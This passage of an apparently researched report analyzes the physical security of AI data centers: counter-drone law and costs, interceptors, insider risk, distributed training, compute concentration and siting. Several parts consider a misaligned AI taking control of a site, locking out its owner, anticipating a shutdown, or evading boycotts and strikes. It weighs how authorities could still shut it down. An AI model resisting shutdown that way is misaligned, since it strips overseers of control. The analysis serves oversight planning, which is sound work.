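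Cheaper interceptors reverse the comparison. If an interceptor drone costs $5,000 (an invented but plausible price) and the defender launches two at each target, stopping the 20-target raid costs $200,000. A concrete shelter can also be cheap for each hit it survives. A $3 million shelter that survives 20 hits costs $150,000 per hit, and less if it survives more.

The main expense of counter-drone defense is keeping sensors, crews and interceptors at every site all year, which the price of one interception leaves out. Defenders need this coverage because an attacker can choose any site on any night. AI companies could afford it. A $10 million system at each of the 99 AI data centers in Epoch AI's inventory would cost about $1 billion, or 3% of the price of the Abilene campus. The shortage of equipment may be harder to overcome. Brigadier General Matthew Ross, who leads the Pentagon's counter-drone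 task force, said in September that demand exceeded supply, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Counter-Drone Task Force Director Sees $30 Billion Annual Market By 2030*.

### Who may lawfully stop a drone

An American company may not jam or shoot down a drone over its own data center. US law treats a drone as an aircraft, which makes destroying one a potential federal crime, and separate laws restrict jamming and hacking. Intercepting a drone's signals may also violate wiretapping law, as the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026) explains.

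Congress gave the Justice and Homeland Security departments exemptions in 2018. In December 2025, the SAFER SKIES Act extended similar powers to state and local police and prison staff who complete federal training. The rules took effect on July 1, 2026, and created two certificates. The first covers detecting drones and warning their pilots, and officers can earn it online. The second covers stopping drones and requires a two-week residential course, though prison staff can take a shorter version. An officer with only the first certificate may not stop a drone even in an emergency, according to Mondaq's *DOJ And DHS Issue Interim Final Rule* (2026).

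The rules also leave the decision to a person. Before acting, officers must judge from all the circumstances that there is a credible threat, and their response must be proportionate. They must tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) within five minutes of switching on a system that can stop drones. Contractors, including a data center's hired guards, can't qualify. As of July 1 the FBI had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies, in a country with roughly 18,000 police departments. A critical site can get a standing plan approved for up to a year, which would let a police department station a trained team there. Without such a plan, officers would almost certainly arrive after the drones. Phelps Dunbar's *SAFER SKIES Act Gives States Power To Block Drone Risks* (2026) notes that the powers expire at the end of 2031.

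The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled in July that trained local officers may use jammers (FCC, *Supporting State, Local, and Tribal Efforts to Counter Drone Threats*). CTIA, the wireless industry's trade group, has asked it to reconsider (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Federal Agencies Establish Framework for State, Local Counter-Drone Operations*, 2026). In November, five federal departments agreed to coordinate their testing of counter-drone equipment with the FAA and FCC. Announcing the agreement, the FBI's director said that federal and local officers had seized more than 700 drones during the 2026 World Cup (MeriTalk, *Five Federal Agencies Agree to Coordinate Counter-Drone Technology, Aviation Safety*). Stopping 20 armed drones would be much harder than catching hobbyists who stray near a stadium.

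A rule proposed by the FAA (2026) would let operators of critical sites request a ban on drone flights overhead. A data center could qualify if losing it might seriously harm national security or several other industries, or if it is an internet hub that handles at least a terabit of traffic a second. A cloud site used by banks might pass, but a campus that only trains AI models might not, because few outside services depend on it. Beveridge & Diamond's *FAA Proposes New Regulation to Enable Companies to Request Drone Flight Restrictions* (2026) points out that the ban would neither physically block a drone nor let the owner interfere with it.

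A bill from Senator Tom Cotton would go further by letting private owners' trained staff disable or destroy threatening drones. CBS News' *Sen. Tom Cotton pushes bill to allow drones to be stopped* reports that it would provide $250 million over five years for equipment. The bill names nuclear plants and key parts of the power grid, and the Department of Homeland Security would decide whether to add data centers.

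Aviation law in other countries also generally forbids jamming or shooting down drones without official permission, according to Stokel-Walker.

These laws slow down hardening, but they also keep data center operators from having weapons. If a misaligned AI took control of an American site now, it would have cameras, locks and perhaps some robots, but no lawful means of shooting at the government's drones. Cotton's bill would change that at any data center it covered.

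### Russia's decree

Russia has made owners responsible for defending their sites. A decree that took effect on August 24, 2026, lets the government take temporary control of critical facilities whose owners fail to protect them adequately, including from drones, or are too slow to repair them. The state property agency normally becomes the manager. It has all the owner's powers except the right to sell, and it pays its costs from the facility's income, according to Kommersant.

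Kommersant also quotes a lawyer, Anton Samokhvalov, who says it is unclear what would trigger a takeover, because a drone hit doesn't prove the owner broke any rule. First Deputy Prime Minister Denis Manturov said the government did not plan to use the power widely.

In early September, *Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats* (Antoniuk, 2026) reported that some data centers had already begun to strengthen the defenses around their outdoor equipment in response to the decree. The strikes on Yandex and Sberbank came a month later, so the measures at those sites were either too late or inadequate. Antoniuk also cites a leaked document in which the oil company Rosneft acknowledged that nets, barriers and smoke screens could not guarantee a facility's safety from explosions or debris.

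After the October strikes, Russia's digital ministry issued guidance that sorts critical data centers into three categories, from those whose loss would disrupt the work of the state for an hour or more to those that matter mainly to one company. It recommends making existing sites less visible from the air, shielding server halls, power and cooling systems from blast, and using jammers. It also calls for a joint center to link operators with the army and emergency services. Operators have already started installing anti-drone nets, according to The Insider. 72news.ru (2026) reports that a November decree required private owners to reserve 10% of their space and capacity for emergencies, though they can keep using it until the government requests it.

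People in the industry expect protection to add 5–10% to the cost of a site. In an article on Sia.ru, Roman Chustuzian of the investment company Kama Flow compares that with losing 87% of a site's value in a strike. On his figures, the spending pays for itself if it lowers the chance of such a loss by about 6–11 percentage points over the life of the building. A reduction that large is much more plausible near Moscow than in Texas, which may be why Russian operators are buying nets and most American ones aren't.

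### Interceptors for sale

Companies have begun to offer air defenses to data centers. Impact Drones, a San Francisco startup, announced two interceptors in 2026: a small four-rotor drone for slow, low targets and a faster jet-powered one for distant targets. Both would be stored in sealed on-site containers. When sensors identified a threat, the drone would launch by itself, burst through the lid and steer by camera, so GPS jamming would not stop it. ServerNews' *Impact Drones готовит автономные дроны-перехватчики для защиты ЦОД* (2026) reported in August that the company hoped to begin trial deliveries by the end of September.

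So far, this system has only a design and a delivery date. A useful trial report would state how many drones the system faced, what kinds they were, what the weather was, and how many it stopped. The trial would also include harmless drones and birds, to show how often the system attacks the wrong target. The US Army has set aside test ranges in Arizona with instruments that help manufacturers see why their systems fail. The Pentagon has also used a laser against drones on the southern border, and the FAA has completed a safety assessment of the laser that addresses the danger to airliners but does not give a hit rate.

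The automatic launch is also a legal problem. In the US, a certified officer has to judge the threat before anyone stops a drone, so a private owner probably couldn't lawfully use the system as ServerNews describes it. A police officer could supervise it, but checking each target would use up much of the minute or so available. In a raid by 20 drones, one person could hardly judge each one separately. The likely compromise is that a person decides an attack is under way and then lets the machine choose its targets.

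### Fewer insiders, or another system to hack?

Automated security seems to protect against insiders, since robots can't be bribed. A door that requires both a valid badge and a matching face is harder to get past than a tired guard. Software can also detect when a technician enters a room unrelated to that day's work.

But most of the people who could do serious damage are electricians, cooling engineers, server technicians and others who need access to the equipment to do their jobs. Even a door system that works perfectly will let them in. Vetting before they start can uncover a false identity or a criminal record, but it can't predict who will take a bribe or develop a grudge two years later. Replacing guards with robots leaves all of these people in place and adds the staff who maintain the robots.

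Replacing guards with automated systems also concentrates power in fewer people. Suppose a site replaces 40 guards with a system run by three administrators, and each person has a one-in-1,000 chance of becoming a saboteur in a given year. The chance of having a saboteur falls from about 4% to 0.3%. But suppose a corrupt guard could disable 1% of the site, while an administrator, who can open every door and switch off every camera, could help disable 30%. The expected annual loss then rises from 0.04% of the site's capacity to 0.09%. Requiring two administrators to approve any major change would remove most of that risk, provided the software enforces the rule and nobody can hack it.

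Security equipment can also be hacked. Tom Patterson of the consulting firm Accenture told IT Brew that drones generally have too little encryption and are vulnerable to hackers, so companies should manage their security drones like any other computer. A hacker who controls a patrol drone can see the site live. Operators increasingly manage cameras and doors at many locations through one cloud system, an interviewee told IT Brew (2025). This is convenient, but a single stolen password could open doors at every location, while a bribed guard can open them at only one.

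An AI that ran a site's whole security system would be its most powerful insider. It could lock out the owner, and it would know about a planned shutdown as soon as someone requested a badge for the job. Police1 raises the question of who can authorize emergency access to a data center during fires and bomb threats, and the same question applies here. One practical safeguard is to keep some doors and power switches that work by hand and have no connection to the security software. The owner would need people to guard the keys to these manual controls, because they would be worth stealing.

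## Redundancy and replacement: engineering trials and measured lead times

Some attacks will get past the guards, barriers and interceptors. The loss then depends on how much spare capacity the owner can switch to and how soon it can replace the rest. Spare capacity is easy to use for a finished AI model but much harder to use for one still in training.

### Why serving spreads easily and training doesn't

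Serving a finished model means answering users' requests. Each request is a separate job, so copies of the model at different sites never need to communicate. If one of ten sites fails, software sends its users to the other nine, which become about 11% busier.

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior, in many small steps. Usually, several groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and use different data to calculate how the parameters should change. The groups then average their results and all apply the same change, so the copies stay identical. No group can start the next step until the slowest has finished.

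For a model with billions of parameters, each exchange involves tens of gigabytes. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, estimate that one exchange over a home internet connection would take tens of minutes, while a whole training step in a data center takes less than a second. Distance adds a delay that more bandwidth can't remove. A signal takes about six milliseconds to travel 700 miles through fiber, roughly a thousand times longer than it takes to cross a good data center network.

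Failures also spread. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Kannan Raj of Oracle calls this problem "the tyranny of large numbers" in RCR Wireless' *Scale-up, scale-out, scale-across take centerstage at OFC* (2026).

Operators keep spare servers and save checkpoints often. If a run fails every three hours and saves a checkpoint every hour, each failure destroys half an hour's work on average, or a sixth of the total. Saving every ten minutes cuts the loss to about 3%, though each save also takes time. A checkpoint protects against an attack only if the owner keeps a copy at another site.

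### Low-communication training

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) traces the idea to federated learning, in which many phones or other devices train a shared model without pooling their data.

All the sites start with the same model. Each trains its copy on different data for a fixed number of steps without contacting the others, then works out how far its parameters have moved. The sites average these movements and apply the result to the model they started from:

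new model = old model + average of (site's model − old model)

In a hypothetical example, one parameter starts at 10. After 30 steps it is 9.6 at one site and 9.2 at another. The average movement is −0.6, so both sites begin the next round at 9.4. The sites exchange changes once instead of 30 times. DiLoCo also adds momentum, which carries part of the earlier rounds' movement into the current one, and this works much better than plain averaging.

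However, the copies drift apart between exchanges. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues at Google (2026) found that different groups' updates point in almost unrelated directions. The average of 16 updates is about a quarter as long as each one, so the model changes too little. They therefore average the lengths and directions separately. In a test with 16 groups, this raised the model's average score from 52.7% to 54.5% on text and from 28.2% to 33.6% on images.

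The original DiLoCo made every site wait for the slowest one at each exchange, but Google's new version removes that wait. A central program collects updates from whichever groups are ready, allows a short grace period for the others, and sends back the result while all the groups keep training. It exchanges one twenty-fourth of the model at each step, which keeps the traffic steady. If a group drops out, the program continues without it. When the group returns, it copies a recent version of the model from one of the others.

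Douillard, Rush and colleagues calculated the bandwidth needed to keep chips at eight data centers computing 95% of the time while training a model with 5 billion parameters. Conventional training needed 198 gigabits a second, and the new method 0.84. Part of the saving comes from storing each number in an update in 4 bits instead of 16, which barely affected the model, although its error was 32% higher at 2 bits.

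*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year, so that one failed about every 26 seconds. A conventional run that could drop its broken sections did 58% of the work it would have done without failures. Dividing the chips into eight independent groups raised that to 88%. Because the simulated chips failed at random and later came back, the test is a better guide to ordinary breakdowns than to a missile strike. The paper also reports that training continued when whole groups dropped out.

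### What the trials achieved

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of the recent public trials. Up to 20 groups, each with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, trained a model with 72 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections. Each group sent only one in 64 of its changes and kept the rest to add to later rounds. This shrank each update from about 288 gigabytes to 2. It also let the groups store each change in 2 bits, the level at which Google's simpler compression had failed.

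| Trial | Parameters | Where it ran | Exchange of updates | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | Up to 14 groups on three continents | 8.3 minutes after every 38 minutes of training | Chips computing 82% of the time |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | Up to 20 groups on the internet | 70 seconds after every 20 minutes of training | Chips computing 94.5% of the time |
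| Google's Decoupled DiLoCo (2026) | 12 billion | Eight groups in four US regions | In the background, over links of 2–5 gigabits a second | About as fast as in one data center |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 330 machines, mostly with consumer chips | In the background | 63% as much training per unit of computing as in a data center |

The efficiency figures measure different things. The 94.5% figure is the share of time a chip is busy, but training can still make less progress per calculation than it would in an ordinary run. The Pluralis figure compares output directly.

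Google's run was also more than 20 times faster than conventional training over the same links. Its researchers call that comparison somewhat contrived, because a company planning conventional training across sites would reserve far more bandwidth.

The models' quality is encouraging but mixed. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Meta's Llama 2, a similar-sized model from 2023 trained on nearly twice as much data, scored 65.6%, but it beat Covenant-72B on several other tests. Psyche Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model also trained over the internet, scored 24.2% on MMLU, no better than guessing. Google's researchers report that *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (Acker, Becker and colleagues, 2025) found worse results with its version of DiLoCo than with ordinary training. The method probably depends heavily on careful tuning.

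All of these runs were small. Covenant-72B, the biggest internet trial, took about 5 × 10²³ calculations, by a common rule of thumb of six calculations per parameter for each word fragment of training text. That is about a thousandth of the 5 × 10²⁶ that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, the largest training run it knew of in mid-2026.

The Pluralis-8B training run would have been very hard to stop by bombing. Over 40 days, machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, and training continued at the same speed. But together the machines had only about as much computing power as 40 Nvidia H100 chips. The run also depended on Pluralis's own servers to admit new machines and save checkpoints, while Covenant's groups passed their updates through storage run by Cloudflare. An authority that wanted to stop such a run could start with these central services rather than the scattered machines.

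### The companies that already train across sites

Google disclosed in 2023 that it had trained its Gemini model in several data centers, and *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* (2026) describes the practice as increasingly common. Microsoft has connected a data center in Atlanta to one in Wisconsin, about 700 miles away, so that the two can train models as a single system, according to GeekWire. In July 2026 the networking company DriveNets (2026) announced that it had joined two clusters 52 miles apart for the computing provider WhiteFiber.

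These companies mainly want more electricity than one site can get. Whether the arrangement also protects them depends on how they divide the work. *PowerScale* (2026) distinguishes splitting the data, where each site trains a full copy of the model, from splitting the model, where each site holds only some of its layers. Sites with full copies could carry on if another site were lost. *PowerScale* says Microsoft splits the model. If so, losing either site would remove part of the model and stop the run, so using two sites would make the run easier to interrupt than using one.

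DriveNets similarly acknowledges that when congestion or a lost connection stalls a job in a closely linked cluster, the chips at both ends sit idle.

### Losing a site halfway through

Suppose four equal sites share a 90-day training run, each with a full copy of the model, and an attack destroys one of them after 45 days. The other three work at three-quarters of the original speed, so the remaining 45 days of work take 60. The run finishes 15 days late, plus the time needed to redo any work since the last checkpoint. If one big site had been doing all the training, a six-month repair would delay the run by about 180 days.

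The delay grows quickly as more sites are lost. If r is the number of days of work remaining and f is the share of capacity destroyed, then

delay = r × f / (1 − f)

Losing two of the four sites in this example delays the run by 45 days, and losing three delays it by 135. An attacker who can reach most of the sites can therefore still cause a long delay.

Low-communication training also reduces the work that has to be redone, because every surviving site has a recent copy of the model. The Covenant groups exchanged updates after every 20 minutes of training, so if one had been destroyed, the run would have lost at most about 20 minutes of that group's work.

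The owner could shorten the delay by bringing in chips from elsewhere. Google tested this by temporarily quadrupling the number of groups during a run. This cut training time by 38%, compared with 20% for conventional training with the same extra chips. Google has also combined two generations of chips in one run without making the model worse, so older machines could help replace newer ones.

### How concentrated AI computing is

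Spreading a training run across sites protects it less if one site holds much of the owner's computing. Analysts measure AI computing capacity in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026) puts the world total at about 20 million in May 2026. In Epoch AI's inventory, the largest single site then had about 760,000, or 4% of the total, and the five largest together had about 3 million, or 15%. If all five were disabled for six months, the world would lose about 7.5% of a year's AI computing.

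An individual company's computing can be much more concentrated. Epoch AI converts OpenAI's disclosed power capacity into about 1.7 million H100 equivalents. OpenAI's largest campus had about 510,000 in May 2026, so a single site may have held as much as 30% of its computing. The share would be lower if OpenAI's total had grown since the disclosure.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. This concentration makes an authorized shutdown simpler, because these five companies could switch off most of the world's AI chips. It helps attackers less, because each company has many sites.

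The largest site's share of the world total has also risen slightly. It was about 3% at the turn of the year, based on the world total of just over 15 million H100 equivalents given in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Since August 2024 the record for the largest site has doubled every seven months, while the computing power of newly sold chips doubles every nine, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If both trends continued, the largest site's share would double in about two and a half years. But Epoch AI projects that the record will double only about every ten months through the start of 2028, in which case the share would roughly stop rising.

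### Power and fiber

A site with its own generators can keep working when an attack cuts off the grid, at least while its fuel lasts. Grid operators now encourage or require such generation because they are short of capacity, not to protect sites from attack. Since December 2025, Ireland's grid operator has required large new data centers to have generation on site or nearby. PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, plans to connect customers faster if they bring their own supply. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes both measures.

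A gas plant on the site still depends on a pipeline. Solar panels and batteries don't, but they need a lot of land. *AI Data Centers Need Pioneers to Deliver Scalable Power via Offgrid AI* (Reinhardt, 2025) describes a 500-megawatt data center with no grid connection that would get 90% of its electricity from the sun and 10% from gas. It would need about 5 million panels covering 19.7 square miles, nearly the area of Manhattan. Reinhardt knew of no such site in operation in August 2025.

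The panels would be hard to destroy, since a bomb that wrecked 20 acres of them would remove less than 0.2% of the solar power. But the batteries and gas generators would together take up only 0.16 square miles, and the computers would have no power at night without them. Reinhardt also warns that the control signals between such devices are inherently insecure, so a hacker might stop the whole plant without damaging any panels.

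Some AI sites are using less backup power. Microsoft's Atlanta data center relies on an unusually dependable grid supply instead of some of the usual backup equipment, according to Converge Digest. The company aims for 99.99% availability, or less than an hour of downtime a year, at the cost of a site designed for 99.9%. The saving makes sense if grid failures are rare accidents, but an attacker can cause one deliberately.

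Fiber is easier to duplicate. Microsoft added more than 120,000 fiber miles across the United States in a year to link its AI sites. The industry usually counts every strand in a cable separately, so a single 700-mile cable with about 170 strands would reach about the same total. The total therefore doesn't show how well the network is protected, which depends on how many separate paths the cables follow and whether any of them share a bridge or tunnel.

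The training method determines how useful a backup route would be. The WhiteFiber clusters exchange data over a connection with a capacity of 111 terabits a second, more than 20,000 times what Google's sites used. If that connection failed, an ordinary internet line could not replace it. A training run that exchanges little data between sites could switch to almost any spare commercial line, and the sites could keep training separately for a while even if every line failed.

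### What takes longest to replace

Song and colleagues estimate that a data center usually takes 18 to 36 months to build. The grid work for a new data center typically takes five to ten years. Total waits range from two years in Mumbai to ten in Tokyo, with two and a half in Dallas and seven in Virginia. An owner rebuilding a damaged site usually keeps its place on the grid, so it can avoid the longest wait unless the attack also destroyed the substation.

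Large transformers, which convert high-voltage electricity for use on the site, are then likely to determine how long recovery takes. Average waits for transformers and power cables roughly doubled between 2021 and 2024, according to International Energy Agency figures that Song and colleagues cite. Reinhardt considers the shortage of large gas turbines worse than that of solar panels, batteries or small turbines. In 2025, buyers of the largest transformers and turbines commonly waited years. A spare transformer stored away from the site could therefore prevent the loss of far more computing time than a spare server could, at a tiny fraction of the cost of the campus.

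Chips can arrive sooner if manufacturers cooperate. Broadcom, which helps Google make its TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, equal in computing power to 2 million H100s. At that rate, five weeks of Broadcom's output would match the computing power of the largest site in May. But the owner would have to be served ahead of other customers, who would then wait longer. Yandex's suppliers expected replacement servers to take up to six months. An AI under a complete boycott would get no chips, and if attackers destroyed the chip factories, as in the modeled strikes, every owner would have to wait for new factories.

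An owner could prepare by keeping an empty building with power and cooling already connected. Song and colleagues give a cost of $11 million per megawatt for Virginia, so a 1.1-gigawatt building would cost about $12 billion. Epoch AI puts the cost of a site that size, including the chips, at $35 billion. The empty building could take new machines from the factory or surviving ones from a damaged site, much as Yandex moved its supercomputers. But the owner would be tempted to put the building into regular use, as with any idle spare.

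Spare capacity can cover only a limited loss. MiroHost had enough spare servers abroad to cover the loss of its Kyiv site, but AWS's Emirates region was designed to withstand the loss of one zone and lost two. Operators can also reroute traffic around a cut cable and run generators when the grid supply fails. If an attack destroys more chips, transformers or turbines than there are spares, only new manufacturing can restore the capacity.

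### Repair without people

Someone also has to install the replacements. Robots have moved tape cartridges in data archives for decades, a task that is easy to automate because the cartridges and slots are uniform. Replacing a server in a liquid-cooled rack is harder because it involves coolant hoses, power connections and data cables. Clearing a burned hall and rebuilding its pipes would be harder still, because the damage differs from hall to hall. The patrol robots now in data centers mostly watch and report.

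In most automatic "repair", software stops using a broken machine and restarts the job on a spare. This works without people until the spares run out. At the failure rate of Meta's Llama 3 run, a cluster of 2,048 servers with eight chips each would have about 2,800 interruptions a year. Restarting fixes many of them. If one in ten needed a person to replace a part (an invented share) and nobody came, about 14% of the servers would be out of service after a year.

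On those numbers, a boycott by repair workers would disable an AI's computers much more slowly than an air strike would. A broken cooling pump or power unit could speed this up by stopping many healthy servers at once. Robots able to replace pumps and servers would make the boycott much less effective for as long as the AI had spare parts.

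## Siting: where AI data centers are being built and why

An owner can add nets, guards and spare parts to a finished data center but can hardly move it, so its site determines much of its exposure to attack. By late 2026, war had begun to influence where data centers are built in the Gulf and Russia. In the United States, which has most of the largest AI sites, developers still choose sites mainly based on electricity, speed and permission to build.

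### What usually decides the location

Energy is usually the most important factor in choosing a site, according to Latitude Media. A consultant it interviewed described a plot that had the right zoning, water and fiber but failed because the grid had no capacity for it. Foley & Lardner's *Foley 2026 Data Center Survey Report* (2026) found that developers, providers and operators all expected energy to be their greatest obstacle until 2030. Among developers, 53% named permits as a top current problem.

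*Inside the Urban Machine*, a study from NYU Tandon School of Engineering, examined the locations of 4,283 American data centers and found that nearby generating capacity predicted them best. Closed coal plants attract developers because their power lines are still in place. Skilled workers and fast internet also mattered, and water shortages mattered less. The study puts 97.5% of the sites in or near cities and towns, but it defines those areas so broadly that more than 90% of Americans live in them. Still, many sites probably have neighbors whom a strike could kill.

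Sales tax matters in choosing a site because the equipment is so expensive. WTOP News' *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant into an AI data* (2026) reports that the developer of a $100 billion project in Kentucky expects to spend about 70% of it on servers, chips and other equipment. A 6% sales tax on $70 billion would be $4.2 billion. Many states exempt such equipment, and an exemption that large is worth far more than the $300 million that concrete shelters for a campus's outdoor units might cost.

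All this favors a few very large campuses. A one-gigawatt grid connection is hard to find, so an owner who gets one has good reason to use all of it. A single campus also needs only one set of permits and keeps the chips close together for training. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the computing equipment at the largest working site could draw about 1,037 megawatts in November, and that the largest planned site will reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028. The record capacity has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

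Sites that big are hard to hide. Epoch AI often estimates a site's power from satellite images of its cooling equipment, and about 80% of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. A government with its own satellites could presumably do better.

RAND's *Evaluating Potential Artificial Intelligence Energy Capacity at Different Data Center Sites* uses five categories to evaluate locations: energy supply, the energy system, supporting infrastructure, the environment, and governance and community. Protection from attack is not one of them. This omission is only weak evidence about what developers consider, since RAND was looking for places with enough power.

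### The votes of November 2026

*Data center site selection strategy update* (Prisco, 2026) said in May that laws, regulation and community action were shaping the choice of American sites as much as access to power. In an August poll by the University of Pennsylvania, about three in five adults opposed new data centers in their area, according to *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (Cook, 2026).

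On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them, as Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

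The United States has more than 35,000 cities, towns and townships, so 41 measures directly affect very few of them. But developers can build only where there is spare power, land and fiber. If six of the ten qualifying towns in a region refuse, four are left, and the safest site may have been in one of the six.

The votes also make it riskier to spread out. A company that wants two gigawatts can seek permission for one campus or for four smaller ones in different towns. If each town has an independent 70% chance of agreeing, the company has only a 24% chance of getting all four. Local opposition therefore probably pushes companies toward fewer, larger sites, although protection against attack requires more, smaller ones.

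### Distance from a war

Much of Russia's data center capacity is around Moscow and St. Petersburg, within reach of Ukrainian drones. Antoniuk notes that as early as 2023, some companies were considering moving data east of the Ural Mountains.

Moving that far adds a delay that chatbot users wouldn't notice, since a signal takes about ten milliseconds to travel 2,000 kilometers through fiber. The main expense is getting power, fiber and staff to a remote place. The distance gives defenders more time, because a drone flying at 180 kilometers an hour needs 11 hours to cover 2,000 kilometers, and they can try to stop it anywhere along the way. But distance offers less protection as weapons improve. Ukrainian drones reached Tyumen, east of the Urals, in October 2025.

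Distance from a border also does nothing against hackers, insiders or the government of the country where the data centers stand.

The United Arab Emirates is too small to protect data centers much through distance, so officials there are considering dispersing them. They had planned a five-gigawatt campus covering ten square miles in Abu Dhabi. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report published in The Straits Times, says the project will now probably become a network of data centers across the country, some of them underground. The redesign also includes interceptors, jamming equipment and probably blast-resistant concrete. The sources were anonymous, and Reuters couldn't determine how close the plan was to final or how it would affect costs. The first phase, a one-gigawatt site costing $30 billion, is continuing with some added protection.

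This is the clearest known case of attacks changing the layout of a large AI project. Separate sites don't have to share a substation or a pipeline, so one hit is less likely to stop everything. But having more sites makes air defense harder. If the country had 100 interceptors, it could put all of them at one campus but only ten at each of ten sites, and an attacker could send every drone to one of those ten.

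### What the strikes did to investment in the Gulf

In September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had still not signed a lease at the Abu Dhabi complex and that the deal appeared to have stalled. The article also appeared in the Hindustan Times as *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). Officials had said that OpenAI would be the first tenant and eventually take one gigawatt, or 20% of the capacity. OpenAI told Reuters that month that it was making good progress. War risk is an obvious possible reason for the delay, but price could also be one.

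Builders have kept working on more than $100 billion of large AI projects in the Gulf despite a sharp rise in insurance costs, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, argues that Iran's attempt to create hesitation failed.

The effect is easier to see in decisions about what to build next. The consultant Tahir Gok told EnterpriseAM that several international developers had said their boards were more cautious about further investment. Microsoft announced in September that it would spend more than $10 billion on Gulf technology by 2030, but only $2 billion of that was new. Gulf governments may keep building anyway because they want their economies to depend less on oil. In Saudi Arabia, the state-backed company Humain still plans more than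 six gigawatts of capacity, according to Prensa Libre's *Medio Oriente mantiene su apuesta por los centros de datos*.

A private company might hesitate to build in the Gulf because even a small risk of attack can outweigh the savings from cheaper electricity. In a rough calculation, a one-gigawatt site running all year uses about 8.8 billion kilowatt-hours, so a price one cent lower per kilowatt-hour saves $88 million a year. If war adds a 1% annual chance of losing half of a $30 billion site, the expected loss is $150 million a year. However, the Gulf also offers modern facilities and easier access to advanced chips.

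In October the speaker of Iran's parliament warned governments, funds and firms in the region not to give land, energy or money to AI companies that he accused of aiding the war. If insurers and boards take the warning seriously, computing in the Gulf will become more expensive even without another Iranian attack.

### Military and other government land

The US Department of Energy identified 16 federal sites for AI data centers in April 2025 and later selected four of them, according to MeriTalk's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center Project*. One of the four is a former uranium plant in Kentucky, where a 1.8-gigawatt campus is planned. *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (U.S. Department of Energy, 2026) attributes the choice of site to its transmission lines, water, fiber and land, and does not mention attack. The department asked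 for offers in November 2025 and expects construction to finish in 2031, so building on government land is not necessarily fast.

Security matters more in the Army's plans. In November 2026 the Army offered companies 25-year leases at nine bases for power plants, with data centers as an option. Holland & Knight's *Army's New SCI RFP Invites Power And Data Center Lease Proposals* (2026) reports that, among data centers, the Army prefers hardened, physically isolated campuses that can handle top-secret work, followed by large commercial AI sites. Companies have until January 18, 2027, to apply.

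Two earlier Army projects are further along. In March the Army chose companies to negotiate for sites in Texas and Utah, which are projected to begin operating in fiscal years 2027 and 2029, according to the U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026). The companies would pay for everything, but the leases were not yet final.

National Law Review's *U.S. Army Seeks Power Generation and Data Center Development at Nine Bases* (2026) says that similar offers in 2025 had mixed results. Developers were wary of leasing restrictions, environmental reviews and base security when they could find comparable private land. Local opposition has since made bases more attractive, because companies there may face fewer local land-use rules. Bases also offer better physical security.

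A data center on a military base may get less protection than its location suggests. In October 2025, the Air Force offered land at five bases, mainly for commercial use. The Air Force's *Have questions about the solicitation for AI data centers?* says the service would try to move the base's fence so that the data center is outside it and workers can reach the site without passing through base security.

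The host base may also have first claim on the electricity. The Army requires each developer to supply the base with backup power within an hour of a grid failure, for at least 14 days. The Air Force wants first right, during an outage, to power from any plant built for the data center. A prolonged attack on the grid could therefore idle the data center's chips while the base kept running, unless the plant was big enough to supply both.

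A military base is also an obvious target in a war. The first phase of the Abu Dhabi project is near an air base that hosts American troops, and Iran attacked that base during the war.

An AI data center on federal land could be harder for outsiders to attack and also easier for the authorities to shut down if its AI were misaligned. The Army generally rejects any financing that would limit its right to end a lease, so the government would have a landlord's legal powers as well as its usual ones, with soldiers nearby to enforce them.

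### Underground halls

Larry Hall, who sells bunkers at the Kansas firm Survival Condo, estimates that a new underground data center would cost more than $2,000 per square foot, about twice the surface price. He told Jones in March 2026 that construction would take over three years, compared with one and a half to three for a surface site.

Hall's figure for surface buildings fits the average cost of American data centers, which was $960 per square foot in the year to November 2025, according to Quartz (2026). His underground price has no similar check, and he has an interest in making bunkers look affordable.

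Construction is a fairly small part of an AI campus's cost. The Kentucky developer expects to spend 30% of its $100 billion on the data center and power plant. If building underground doubled that share, the project would cost $130 billion. The actual cost would probably be lower, since the power plant would stay on the surface.

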